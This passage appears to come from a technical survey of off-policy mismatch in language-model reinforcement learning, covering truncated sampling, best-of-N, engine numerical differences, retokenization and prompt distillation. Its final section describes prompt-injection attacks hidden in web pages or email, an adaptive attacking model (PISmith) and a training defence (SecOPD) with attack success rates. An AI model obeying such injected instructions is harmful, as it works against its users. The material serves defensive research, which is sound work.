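The two ways of handling cut-off responses change entropy in opposite directions only when the sampler and learner differ. The directions reverse at temperature 1.2, as the theorem predicts. The third row also shows that truncation alone did not cause the effect.

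Correcting with exact token-level importance ratios removed only 2% of the difference between the two rules. This fits the argument above, since the sampler kept about 99% of the probability on average, so the ratios were close to 0.99. Reusing each batch for four updates with PPO's clipping made the difference about seven times larger. Even a mild top-p of 0.99 produced 28% of the effect.

In longer runs where cut-off responses counted as failures, the drift lowered accuracy on held-out problems from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. Setting the average advantage per token to zero only delayed the collapse, because failed responses tend to pass through states where the model is less confident, and truncation removes more probability in those states. Negative advantages therefore coincide with large values of μ − π and flatten the policy even when the average advantage is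 zero. Top-k then discards more probability from the flatter policy, so the next update flattens it more strongly. With plain sampling, training with the same zero-average rule reached 68% to 71% accuracy after 100 steps.

The larger experiment used a 9B model, a version of Qwen distilled from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6. It started from step 20 of an earlier run that had used truncated sampling without correction, when accuracy was 78.7%. Ten more uncorrected steps lowered accuracy to 75.3%, averaged over four random seeds. Setting the average advantage to zero gave 83.5%, and truncating the learner to match the sampler gave 84.2%. With plain sampling, setting the average advantage to zero raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

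The 8.8-point gain has a 95% interval of 2.6 to 15.1. Every run started from a checkpoint that had already drifted, so part of the improvement may be recovery from earlier damage. In a third model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the effects had the same signs, but entropy changed only about an eighth as much as in the 2B model. The direction of the drift therefore looks well established, but its size depends on the model.

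It is hard to know how many developers are affected. Wang and colleagues surveyed 123 technical reports, papers and public recipes. They excluded 18 that they had collected specifically because the software truncates by default. Of the remaining 105, 50 did not disclose their training sampler. Of the 55 that did, 46 sampled without truncation and at the same temperature the learner used, two truncated with a correction, and seven (13%) had an uncorrected mismatch. Most reports on large models did not disclose their sampler, so the 13% describes public recipes and may not hold for commercial training.

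Default settings can also cause a mismatch. The training framework ROLL samples by default at temperature 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50, but applies none of these settings in the learner. In Megatron-LM, another framework, the training code appears to leave top-k unset, so the server takes the value from the model's configuration file, which sets it to 20 for Qwen3.

### Replaying the mask, or sampling without truncation

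The most direct correction gives the learner the same truncation as the sampler. For each token that it draws, the engine records the sampling mask, meaning which tokens were allowed at that step. The learner sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity before its own softmax, so that

log π_S(a) = log π(a) − log π(S).

In the four-token example, the learner's probabilities become 0.526, 0.316, 0.158 and 0, the same as the sampler's. If the sampler draws the first token with an advantage of 1, the logits change by η times 0.474, −0.316, −0.158 and 0. With a constant advantage, the average change in the logits over the sampler's draws is now zero. The learner and sampler also have the same set of possible tokens, so ordinary importance ratios can again correct for any later change in the weights.

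According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2, Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Cognition's SWE-1.7 all replay the mask in this way. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an earlier, related algorithm that optimises a policy over a top-p vocabulary, taking the allowed set from a periodically updated copy of the policy.

A trainer could instead recompute the allowed set from the learner's logits, which avoids storing the mask. The experiments above used this method, and about 0.06% of sampled tokens fell outside the recomputed set because of small numerical differences between the engine and the learner. Score centering, which subtracts the sampler's average gradient from each token's gradient, gives exactly the same update as replaying the mask when the mismatch comes from truncation. The equivalent correction for temperature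 is to divide the learner's logits by T.

The alternative is to sample at temperature 1 without truncation, which leaves nothing to correct. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned off top-p in their experiments on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model because the bound they rely on, like the importance ratio, fails for tokens the sampler can never draw. The drawback is that rare tokens return to the rollouts, and long outputs often contain them.

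Each choice trains a different policy. Training with a replayed mask improves the truncated policy, and excluded tokens receive no direct update. Training without truncation improves the full distribution, which users may still truncate when they run the model. For example, NVIDIA recommends temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.95 for running DeepSeek-V3.2 locally.

The 9B experiment provides some evidence that a model trained on plain samples can still do well under truncated decoding. Wang and colleagues evaluated every model with the truncated sampler, and those trained with plain sampling scored 84.0%, almost the same as the 84.2% for models whose learner matched the truncation. The damage in that experiment came from a difference between the sampler and learner during training, while changing the sampler after training did little harm.

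### Best-of-N as a policy

Some decoding methods choose among complete responses. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N independent responses, a scoring function ranks them, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. If each response is correct with probability 0.2 and the scorer always recognises a correct one, the method fails only when all N are wrong. With N = 5 it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, though the weights are unchanged and each response still has a 20% chance of being correct.

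Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, define best-of-N sampling as a policy of its own, in which the probability of a response is the probability that it scores highest among N draws. Suppose a model has four possible responses with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and rarer responses score higher than more common ones. Best of 5 returns them with probabilities 0.031, 0.296, 0.446 and 0.226, so the response that greedy decoding would always give becomes the least likely.

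If no two responses have the same score and each has a very small probability, there is a simple formula:

π_N(y) = N · π(y) · C(y)^(N−1),

where C(y) is the probability that a fresh response scores lower than y. With N = 5, a response of median quality appears 5 × 0.5⁴ = 0.31 times as often as in plain sampling, and the very best appear almost five times as often. A log that holds only the winning responses is therefore off-policy data for the model that wrote them.

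The scorer is part of this policy, and its mistakes matter more as N grows. For example, a model's responses might be correct with probability 0.2, obviously wrong with probability 0.78, and wrong in a way that the scorer rates above any correct answer with probability 0.02. The procedure succeeds if at least one response is correct and none is of this last kind, which has probability 0.98ᴺ − 0.78ᴺ. This is 20% for one sample, 62% for five and 73% for ten, but only 13% for a hundred.

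Schweisthal and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. For each of 1,319 school mathematics problems, they took 512 responses from three models and ranked them with a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. As N, the number of responses compared, grew, the top-ranked response's score kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. A developer therefore cannot choose N from the score alone.

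### Training for the procedure used at inference

Ordinary training optimises the wrong objective for a model that will run with best-of-N. It maximises the expected reward of a single response, while best-of-N benefits from a policy that is occasionally excellent. For example, one policy might always write responses of quality 6, while another writes responses of quality 10 with probability 0.3 and quality 3 otherwise. The first is better for a single response, averaging 6 against 5.1. With best-of-4, the second averages 8.3 and the first still averages 6.

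Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, change the reward to suit the procedure used at inference. They aim to improve the inference-time win rate, which is how often a response from the trained model beats one from the original model when both use the same procedure. They prove that for any such procedure there is a transformed reward for which ordinary training, with the usual penalty on KL divergence from the original model, gives the best policy. The ideal transformation depends on the policy it produces, which makes it impractical to compute for a real language model, so they approximate it in three steps.

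1. For each training prompt, the original model writes 100 responses. The trainer replaces the reward of a new response with u, the fraction of those 100 that it beats (a tie counts as half). This removes differences in scale between prompts.
2. The trainer transforms u. For best of 4 it uses e^(10u), which makes a move from the 90th percentile to the top worth about 55 times as much as a move from the 50th to the 60th.
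3. Standard reinforcement learning, here PPO, maximises the transformed reward.

For safety, the relevant procedure can be worst-of-N rather than best-of-N, because an attacker can ask the same question N times and keep the most harmful answer. In that case, the second step uses −e^(−10u), which puts nearly all the weight on avoiding the worst responses.

The experiments used PaLM-2 S, an older Google model. Compared with the best competing training method, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher on a dataset of helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher on summaries of Reddit posts. On harmlessness, the worst-of-4 win rate was up to 5% higher. These are the largest gains over a range of penalty strengths. The judge was a bigger PaLM-2 model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. Both e^(5u) and e^(10u) beat the other methods for N of 2, 4 and 32, so the transformation does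 not have to match N exactly.

InfAlign leaves a gap between the policy in training and the deployed one, since PPO still samples and updates on single responses. It works because the gap is known in advance and the reward is adjusted for it. Replaying the sampling mask instead makes the learner's distribution the same as the sampler's. This is practical for truncation, where the change to each token's probability is easy to compute, but much harder for best-of-N, where a response's probability depends on how it ranks among the model's other possible responses.

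## Differences between the software that generates and the software that trains

Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation removes the decoding mismatch. In most training systems, the learner and the sampler still assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, because two different programs compute them.

Developers use separate programs for generation and training for speed. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates text one token at a time for many requests at once. A training engine such as FSDP or Megatron processes each finished text all at once, stores the intermediate results needed to compute gradients, and spreads the weights over many processors. After an update, the system copies the new weights to the inference engine.

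In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out what this arrangement does to the policy gradient. The update becomes

θ ← θ + η · E[ R(a) ∇ log π_train(a) ], with a drawn from π_infer,

where η is the learning rate and the subscripts name the engine that computes each probability. Both engines hold the same θ, but in experiments with the model Qwen2.5-32B, vLLM gave certain tokens a probability of 1 while FSDP gave them 0. This difference is the training-inference mismatch.

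### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If we add 1 to 256, the result rounds back to 256, and the same happens when we add another 1. If we add the two 1s first, the total is 258. Engines usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

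*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling et al., 2026) gives two reasons why engines add numbers in different orders. The engines' kernels, the GPU programs for single operations such as matrix multiplication, come from different libraries. A kernel may also split its sums differently depending on how many requests it is processing, so even a single engine can give the same text different probabilities at busy and quiet times.

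Most of the resulting differences are tiny. In one answer by Qwen3-8B, the two engines gave nearly the same probabilities to most words of a sentence that began "The problem states that there exist real numbers". But at the position of "that", the training engine gave its highest probability, 0.56, to a colon with a line break.

Mixture-of-experts models make large differences more common. In each layer, a router scores many subnetworks, called experts, and sends the token through only the few with the highest scores. If two experts at the cutoff score 0.3001 and 0.3000, a rounding difference can swap them, and the token passes through different weights. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the engines' logits. In an ordinary model the differences stayed small, as expected from rounding. In a mixture-of-experts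 model most were also small but a few were very large, and the large ones became more common as the engines chose different experts in more layers.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, found that the largest gap between the two engines in a response grows as the response gets longer and as the engines differ more in how they divide the work among processors.

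### From tokens to whole rollouts

Suppose the logarithm of each token's importance ratio has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a typical ratio is off by about 1%. These errors add up over a rollout of T tokens, giving a total error in the logarithm with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √T. That is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 1.0 for 10,000. At 10,000 tokens, a rollout whose error is one standard deviation above the median gets about 2.7 times the weight of a rollout with the median error.

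The effective sample size measures how much information remains when weights are this uneven. The documentation of Swift, a training library, defines it as 1/E[(w/E[w])²], where w is the weight of a sample, so it equals 1 when all weights are the same. If the log-weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it equals e^(−σ²). In the example it is 0.9999 for single tokens but 0.37 for rollouts of 10,000 tokens, so 1,000 rollouts carry about as much information as 370 equally weighted ones. If the rollouts are 40,000 tokens long, 1,000 of them carry about as much information as 18 equally weighted ones.

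This is why many corrections use token-level ratios.

### Truncated importance sampling

Yao and colleagues' remedy, truncated importance sampling (TIS), multiplies each token's gradient by its importance ratio but caps the ratio at a constant C:

gradient = E[ min(π(a)/μ(a), C) · A · ∇ log π(a) ], with a drawn from μ,

where A is the advantage. If a token has probability 0.001 in the inference engine and 0.05 in the training engine, its ratio is 50, and without a cap it could dominate the batch. With C = 2 it counts only twice. The capped estimate is less noisy but slightly biased, since such tokens now count for less than they should.

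PPO already uses a ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the old policy's, and developers have two obvious ways to compute the old probabilities.

- They can recompute them with the training engine. The ratio then starts at exactly 1, which hides the mismatch.
- They can use the probabilities that the inference engine recorded. These describe the real sampler, but PPO's clipping, which is meant to limit changes in the weights, may now discard tokens before any weight has changed.

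TIS recomputes the old probabilities for PPO's own ratio and multiplies the loss by a separate, capped ratio between the two engines. Yao and colleagues found that only TIS worked consistently with Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both simpler options failed, as did an uncapped ratio.

TIS also improved training of the 32B model on harder mathematics. With a 1.5B model, where the engines differed less, it did not always help, but it did no harm.

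Generation took about 70% of the training time for the 32B model. Storing numbers in 8 bits speeds up generation but widens the mismatch with the training software, which truncated importance sampling (TIS) can correct for. Training on 8-bit rollouts with TIS matched training on 16-bit rollouts with TIS, and beat training on 16-bit rollouts without it.

### When the mismatch makes training collapse

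A collapse in reinforcement learning can have many causes, such as a bad learning rate or a faulty reward. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, an inference engine whose log-probabilities match those of FSDP bit for bit. They trained the same models with VeXact and with vLLM, and changed nothing else.

The first test used the plain policy gradient, with one update per batch, to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on responses of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM, results improved until step 280 and then declined. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534.

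The second test used Qwen3-1.7B, which has no experts, and trained it with GRPO. This algorithm compares each response with others to the same problem and clips its ratios as PPO does. With VeXact, the reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With vLLM's recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely. Repetitions with other random seeds and a Llama model led to the same conclusion, though all the tasks were mathematical.

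Using recorded probabilities fails because it corrects only the denominator of the ratio. The gradient still improves the policy computed by the training engine, and some of that improvement is lost when the weights are loaded back into vLLM. Zhong and colleagues checked whether each update raised the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowered the probability of the others. In the first ten steps on GSM8K, the probability moved in the wrong direction for 17.3% of tokens with vLLM and for none with VeXact.

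The problem can occur without the usual warning signs. With recomputed probabilities, estimates of the KL divergence stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. The average difference in log-probability between the engines was also small, and only the largest differences per batch, near 1.0, stood out.

The mismatch does not harm every training run. Yao and colleagues thought it might be negligible when they trained a 32B model on GSM8K, which is easy for a model that size. Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on the same problems without correcting for the mismatch, and all three ended with higher average accuracy than they started with. The mismatch therefore seems mostly harmless in short runs on easy problems when the maximum differences are small. Long responses, hundreds of updates and expert routing all make a collapse more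 likely, but no published threshold separates safe runs from unsafe ones.

When Zhong and colleagues combined TIS with a rule that rejects whole rollouts whose accumulated mismatch is too large, training came close to the VeXact result. But the rule throws away useful data, and its thresholds are hard to set without a zero-mismatch run for comparison.

### Calibrated ratios

A fixed cap treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. Write p for the training engine's probability of a token, q for the inference engine's, and ε for the difference between their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)). Yu and colleagues show that the ratio is

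p/q = p + (1 − p)e^ε.

If the engines disagree by the same amount in log-odds, ε = 2, on two tokens, the ratio is 1.06 for a token with p = 0.99 and 6.75 for a token with p = 0.1. A cap of 2 leaves the first ratio unchanged and cuts the second by 70%.

Measurements on a mixture-of-experts model showed that ε depends very little on confidence. Its spread changed by less than a factor of two while 1 − p ranged over six orders of magnitude. Calibrated importance sampling (CIS) therefore caps e^ε at 1 + λ for every token, which is the same as capping the ratio at

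1 + λ(1 − p).

With the default λ of 2.3, the caps are 1.023 for the confident token and 3.07 for the uncertain one. The method also stops the cap from getting closer to 1 than the precision of the stored log-probabilities allows.

Yu and colleagues compared the corrections by training on GSM8K and testing on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three seeds. IcePop, another correction, ignores every token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range.

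| Model | Before training | No correction | Uncapped ratio | TIS | IcePop | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 28.93 | 30.99 | 32.48 | 31.40 | 34.18 | 34.78 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.21 | 35.83 | 35.47 | 36.02 | 36.73 | 37.16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.84 | 68.26 | 68.72 | 69.14 | 68.99 | 69.88 |

CIS scored highest each time, but it beat IcePop by less than a point. On the first model, CIS scored between 32.53 and 34.08 with the other positive values of λ that Yu and colleagues tried, all below IcePop's 34.18, so CIS's lead depends on a well-chosen λ.

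Poor corrections were far more harmful than no correction. A fixed cap of 1.13 clipped about as many tokens as CIS did but lowered the first model's accuracy to 8.88%. Adding a lower limit to CIS, which raised small ratios, lowered that model's accuracy to 6.01%.

### Removing the numerical differences

Developers can also prevent the mismatch by making both engines compute the same results. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests the engine is processing. VeXact combines them with kernels and model code shared by both engines, since a fixed order in one engine does not help if the other uses a different order. Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot always divide up their work in the fastest way.

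An option that takes less computation is FP16, another 16-bit format. It keeps ten binary digits of the fraction, compared with seven in BF16, so its rounding errors are eight times smaller. But its range is narrower, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero. Qi, Liu and colleagues solve this in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) with loss scaling, an established technique. The software multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor before the update. With a factor of 65,536, the gradient becomes 0.00066, which FP16 can store. This takes only a few lines of code in common training frameworks.

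In Yu and colleagues' comparison, FP16 raised average accuracy by at most 0.3 points over no correction. Finer rounding makes the engines less likely to select different experts but does not guarantee that they select the same ones.

In routing replay, the inference engine records which experts each token used in each layer, and the training engine sends the token through the same ones. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and reported more stable training. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 experts per token in each of 48 layers, so the inference engine has to record about 3.8 million expert choices for a 10,000-token rollout.

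Moving this data can slow training. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system of the same name, reports that replay lengthened each step by 32% on verl, a widely used framework, but by only 1.9% on Relax. Replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% on both. The reward followed the same course with and without replay, so the experiment is clearer evidence that replay slows training than that it helps.

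### Older weights in asynchronous training

Even engines with identical arithmetic compute different token probabilities if their weights differ, which is normal in asynchronous training, where generation continues during updates. If new weights arrive partway through a 10,000-token rollout, version 7 may have generated the first 6,000 tokens and version 8 the rest. No single version then gives the sampling probabilities for the whole rollout, so the engine has to record each token's probability when it samples that token.

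Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this policy lag from numerical error by running the training engine once more with the old weights. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.40, the training engine gives it 0.41 with the same old weights, and the current weights give it 0.50. Then

log(0.50/0.40) = log(0.50/0.41) + log(0.41/0.40), or 0.223 = 0.198 + 0.025.

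The first term on the right is the lag and the second is the numerical discrepancy.

They trained small Qwen3 models for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One sampler used 8-bit numbers but received new weights after every step, while the other used 16-bit numbers and kept its initial weights throughout. The table shows final test accuracy for the 0.6B model, which started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with on-policy training. Score centering subtracts the sampler's average gradient.

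| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Sampler with initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance ratios capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The 8-bit discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 nats per token for the whole run. On long responses it added up to 8.9 nats, which changes the whole-rollout ratio by a factor of more than 7,000, but the corrected gradients showed no bias beyond ordinary noise. A large total discrepancy is therefore not necessarily harmful by itself.

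The lag grew a hundredfold because each update on old data contains an error that moves the learner further from the sampler, which makes the error in the next update larger. Importance ratios slow this growth only while they stay fairly even. On the 1.7B model, their effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, and from then on the model drifted away from on-policy training. It ended at 0.5% accuracy, compared with 57.6% with on-policy data.

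Li and colleagues' method applies centering to the numerical discrepancy and clipped ratios to the lag. It also copies the current weights to the sampler when the effective sample size drops below one half. With this method, the 1.7B model reached 51.9% with only one extra copy of the weights per run. The method requires an additional pass of the training engine at each step and a sampler that returns its 128 most probable tokens.

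Without the extra copy, two of three runs fell below their starting accuracy, although their KL divergence on the old sampler's texts looked normal. The learner had shifted probability towards tokens that the old sampler almost never drew, so the change could not show up in the ratios or the KL estimate.

Going forty steps without new weights is harsher than normal practice. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang and colleagues sent new weights to the sampler either after every step or after every eight. Ordinary GRPO and GSPO, a variant with one length-adjusted ratio per response, both collapsed after more than 400 steps with the eight-step interval, but not when the sampler got new weights after every step.

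Their staleness-adaptive limits tighten PPO's clipping for the 10% of tokens with the most extreme ratios. If the usual upper limit is 1.2 and a token's log-ratio is twice the cutoff for that 10%, the new limit is 1 + 0.2/(1 + 2²) = 1.04. The rule tightens only the limit on the side where the ratio already lies, so updates that bring the learner back towards the sampler are unaffected. Training already computes these ratios, so the main drawback is losing the learning signal from clipped updates. The table gives each run's best AIME 2024 score, in percent.

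| Method | New weights every step | New weights every 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 32.25 | 31.46, then collapse |
| GSPO with routing replay | 34.00 | 33.13 |
| GSPO with adaptive limits | 34.17 | 32.71 |
| GSPO with both | 35.83 | 34.79 |

The competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the ranking is uncertain. The collapses are stronger evidence than the differences between the best scores.

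### Retokenization

The generation and training engines can use different tokens for the same text. In Qwen2.5's vocabulary, "The" is one token, but "T" and "he" are tokens too. If the model samples "T" and then "he", and the system passes on only the text, the training engine will normally encode it as "The". The reward is the same, but the update changes the probability of a token that the model did not sample.

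Agents are especially prone to this because harnesses usually exchange text with the model. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that each new call re-encodes the earlier conversation, and that the harness may also have changed spaces or repaired invalid JSON.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much re-tokenizing rollouts changes a training update. From one checkpoint, they computed an update on a batch of eight rollouts, then a second update on the same rollouts with some tokens split in two. For scale, they computed a third on a different batch. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition, splitting one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as changing the batch did. The shifts pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they would not fully average out.

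Real systems change far fewer tokens. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded actual samples, up to 5.2% of rollouts changed but at most 0.08% of tokens. They also trained on GSM8K with a tenth of the tokens split. The runs with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, but the 95% interval for the average difference included zero. *AT²PO* (2026), by contrast, identifies retokenization as a key source of instability in training a Qwen3-4B search agent. Both findings could hold if repeated tool calls cause more changes than single answers to arithmetic problems do, but neither study tests this.

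The remedy is to pass the sampled tokens' ids (their numbers in the vocabulary) through the whole system. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that keeps the ids of all earlier replies and encodes only new material, such as tool results. This requires an engine that returns ids, but *Polar* (2026) notes that model providers' interfaces may return only text or parsed tool calls.

If the token ids in one call do not match those in the next, the trainer can treat each call as a separate example. This is exact, but the trainer processes much of the same text repeatedly. In an agent run of 20 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, the separate examples total 210,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for a single joined sequence. The trainer can avoid this repetition by substituting the stored ids and joining the calls, but *Agent Lightning v1.0* warns that this also changes the prompt under which the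 learner scores the next reply.

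## System prompts: one set of weights, several behaviours

A network processes a system prompt as ordinary tokens at the start of its context. The attention layers let every later position draw on those tokens, so the prompt can affect the logits for each token of the reply without changing the weights.

For a user's message x and two system prompts p and q, one set of weights gives two distributions over replies y, π(y | p, x) and π(y | q, x).

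Suppose a trainer samples replies y to an input x under system prompt p, but computes the gradient under system prompt q. The sampler is π(y | p, x) and the learner is π(y | q, x), so the data is off-policy even though both use the same model. This holds whether we count the prompt as part of the state or part of the policy. The importance ratio is π(y | q, x)/π(y | p, x), which can be very large or very small for a long reply because its token ratios multiply.

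### A training signal from the prompt alone

The coding agent described earlier asks before it deletes files with probability 0.9 under a cautious prompt and 0.2 without it. If a trainer fine-tunes it on its own samples, with no reward, the average push on the logit for asking is the sampler's probability of asking minus the learner's, as with truncated sampling.

- If the trainer uses the cautious prompt for both sampling and training, the push is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. On average the agent learns nothing from its own output.
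- If the trainer samples with the prompt and trains without it, the push is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. It disappears only when the unprompted agent also asks 90% of the time.

An exact importance ratio would cancel this push. It would weight asking by 0.2/0.9 and not asking by 0.8/0.1, so the average push would be 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. The mismatch damages training under a truncated sampler, but here it is the only source of what the model learns, so a trainer who wants the model to learn this behaviour has to leave out the ratio.

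### How far training carries over to other prompts

Because all prompts share the same weights, training under one prompt also affects behaviour under others, though not necessarily by the same amount. In a toy model, the probability of some behaviour is 1/(1 + exp(−(w + vs))), where s is 1 if a certain prompt is present and 0 otherwise. The weight w acts under all prompts and v only under this one. We start with w = −3, which gives the behaviour a probability of 4.7% without the prompt. We then train on examples that all show the behaviour, stopping when its probability in the training context reaches 95%.

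When the prompt is present, w and v have the same gradient, so each supplies half of the required rise in the logit.

| Prompt during training | v at the start | Final rate with that prompt | Final rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% |
| Irrelevant to the behaviour | 0 | 95% | 49% |
| Requests the behaviour | 5 | 95% | 7% |

The requesting prompt already produces the behaviour 88% of the time before training, so little remains to learn and w barely changes. The irrelevant prompt also reduces the carry-over, because v absorbs half of the change. These percentages are only illustrative, since a real network has many more ways to tie behaviour to a prompt. Both effects do appear in experiments.

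Several training methods make deliberate use of differences between prompts.

| Method | Sampling prompt | Training prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | Instructions | No instructions | No instructions |
| On-policy context distillation | No instructions | None for the student, instructions for the teacher | No instructions |
| SecOPD | Input containing an attack | The same for the student, a clean input for the teacher | Inputs with or without attacks |
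| Recontextualization | Discourages misbehaviour | Permits misbehaviour | Ordinary prompt |
| Inoculation on a fixed dataset | Whatever produced the dataset | Requests the unwanted trait | Ordinary prompt |
| Inoculation during reinforcement learning | Requests or permits the unwanted trait | The same as for sampling | Ordinary prompt |

### Context distillation

A long prompt takes up space in the context window and adds computation to every request. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) proposed to avoid this through distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. The paper's prompt was meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. The contractors who talked to the models seem to have noticed a small loss of quality after distillation.

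In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) applied the idea to reasoning. The model receives instructions and a task, then writes out its working and a final answer. The trainer discards the instructions and the working, and fine-tunes the same model to give that answer when it sees only the task. The discarded context can also include worked examples. On SPIDER, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, distilling examples this way beat ordinary fine-tuning on them by 9%.

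In both cases the student trains on text that the prompted model wrote. Once deployed, it has to continue from its own text, which may contain mistakes that the prompted model would not have made. Alternatively, the student can write the reply during training. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) calls distillation off-policy if the rollout comes from the teacher, whose prompt includes the extra context, and on-policy if it comes from the student, whose prompt does not.

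Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, describe the on-policy variant in three steps.

1. The student receives the input x without the context c and writes a reply y.
2. The teacher, by default a frozen copy of the student's initial weights, reads c, x and y and gives its own distribution at each position of y.
3. Training lowers KL(π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)), averaged over the positions.

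They tested this with system prompts that an earlier method had optimised for medical questions and for safety classification. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 test questions per task.

| Task and model | No prompt | Prompt in context | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
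| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Distillation moved the benefit of the prompt into the weights in every case, and the students scored higher than the prompted model, though a perfect copy would only match it. The advantage of on-policy over off-policy distillation is less certain, because each score has a sampling error of about two points and the two methods differed in the direction of the KL divergence as well as the source of the rollouts.

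*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods in which the teacher's extra context is a reference solution, an expert's demonstration or feedback on the student's attempt, rather than a prompt.

### Teaching a model to ignore an attack

The student can also be the one with the extra context. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to respond to such material as if the hidden instructions were absent.

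1. The trainer takes a trusted instruction with harmless data, the clean input, and makes an attacked copy by inserting a hostile instruction into the data.
2. The student writes a rollout from the attacked input.
3. A frozen copy of the initial model reads the clean input followed by the student's tokens, and assigns each token a probability.
4. Each token's advantage is log π_teacher(token | clean input) − log π(token | attacked input), where both probabilities also depend on the tokens before it.

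Suppose the student answers the user's question and then begins to obey the attacker. An ordinary word of the answer might have probability 0.30 for the student and 0.33 for the teacher, which gives an advantage of about +0.1. The first word of the attacker's sentence might have probability 0.6 for the student and 0.001 for the teacher, which gives an advantage of −6.4. A single reward for the whole reply could not distinguish the answer from the text that obeys the attacker.

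The student samples and trains on the kind of input it will receive in deployment, so this data is on-policy. Only the teacher's context is different. The teacher gets the clean version of the input, which the trainer can supply because the trainer inserted the attack.

Peng and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B on 19,000 examples from a public instruction dataset. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence, learns from pairs of secure and insecure replies, while the GRPO version learns from one reward per reply. SEP tests whether models keep instructions and data apart. Its hardest version uses PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model against each defence and counts an attack as successful if any of ten attempts works. AgentDojo tests agents that use tools, and none of the training examples involved tool use.

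| Defence | SEP, fixed attacks succeed | SEP, PISmith succeeds | AgentDojo attacks succeed | AgentDojo utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

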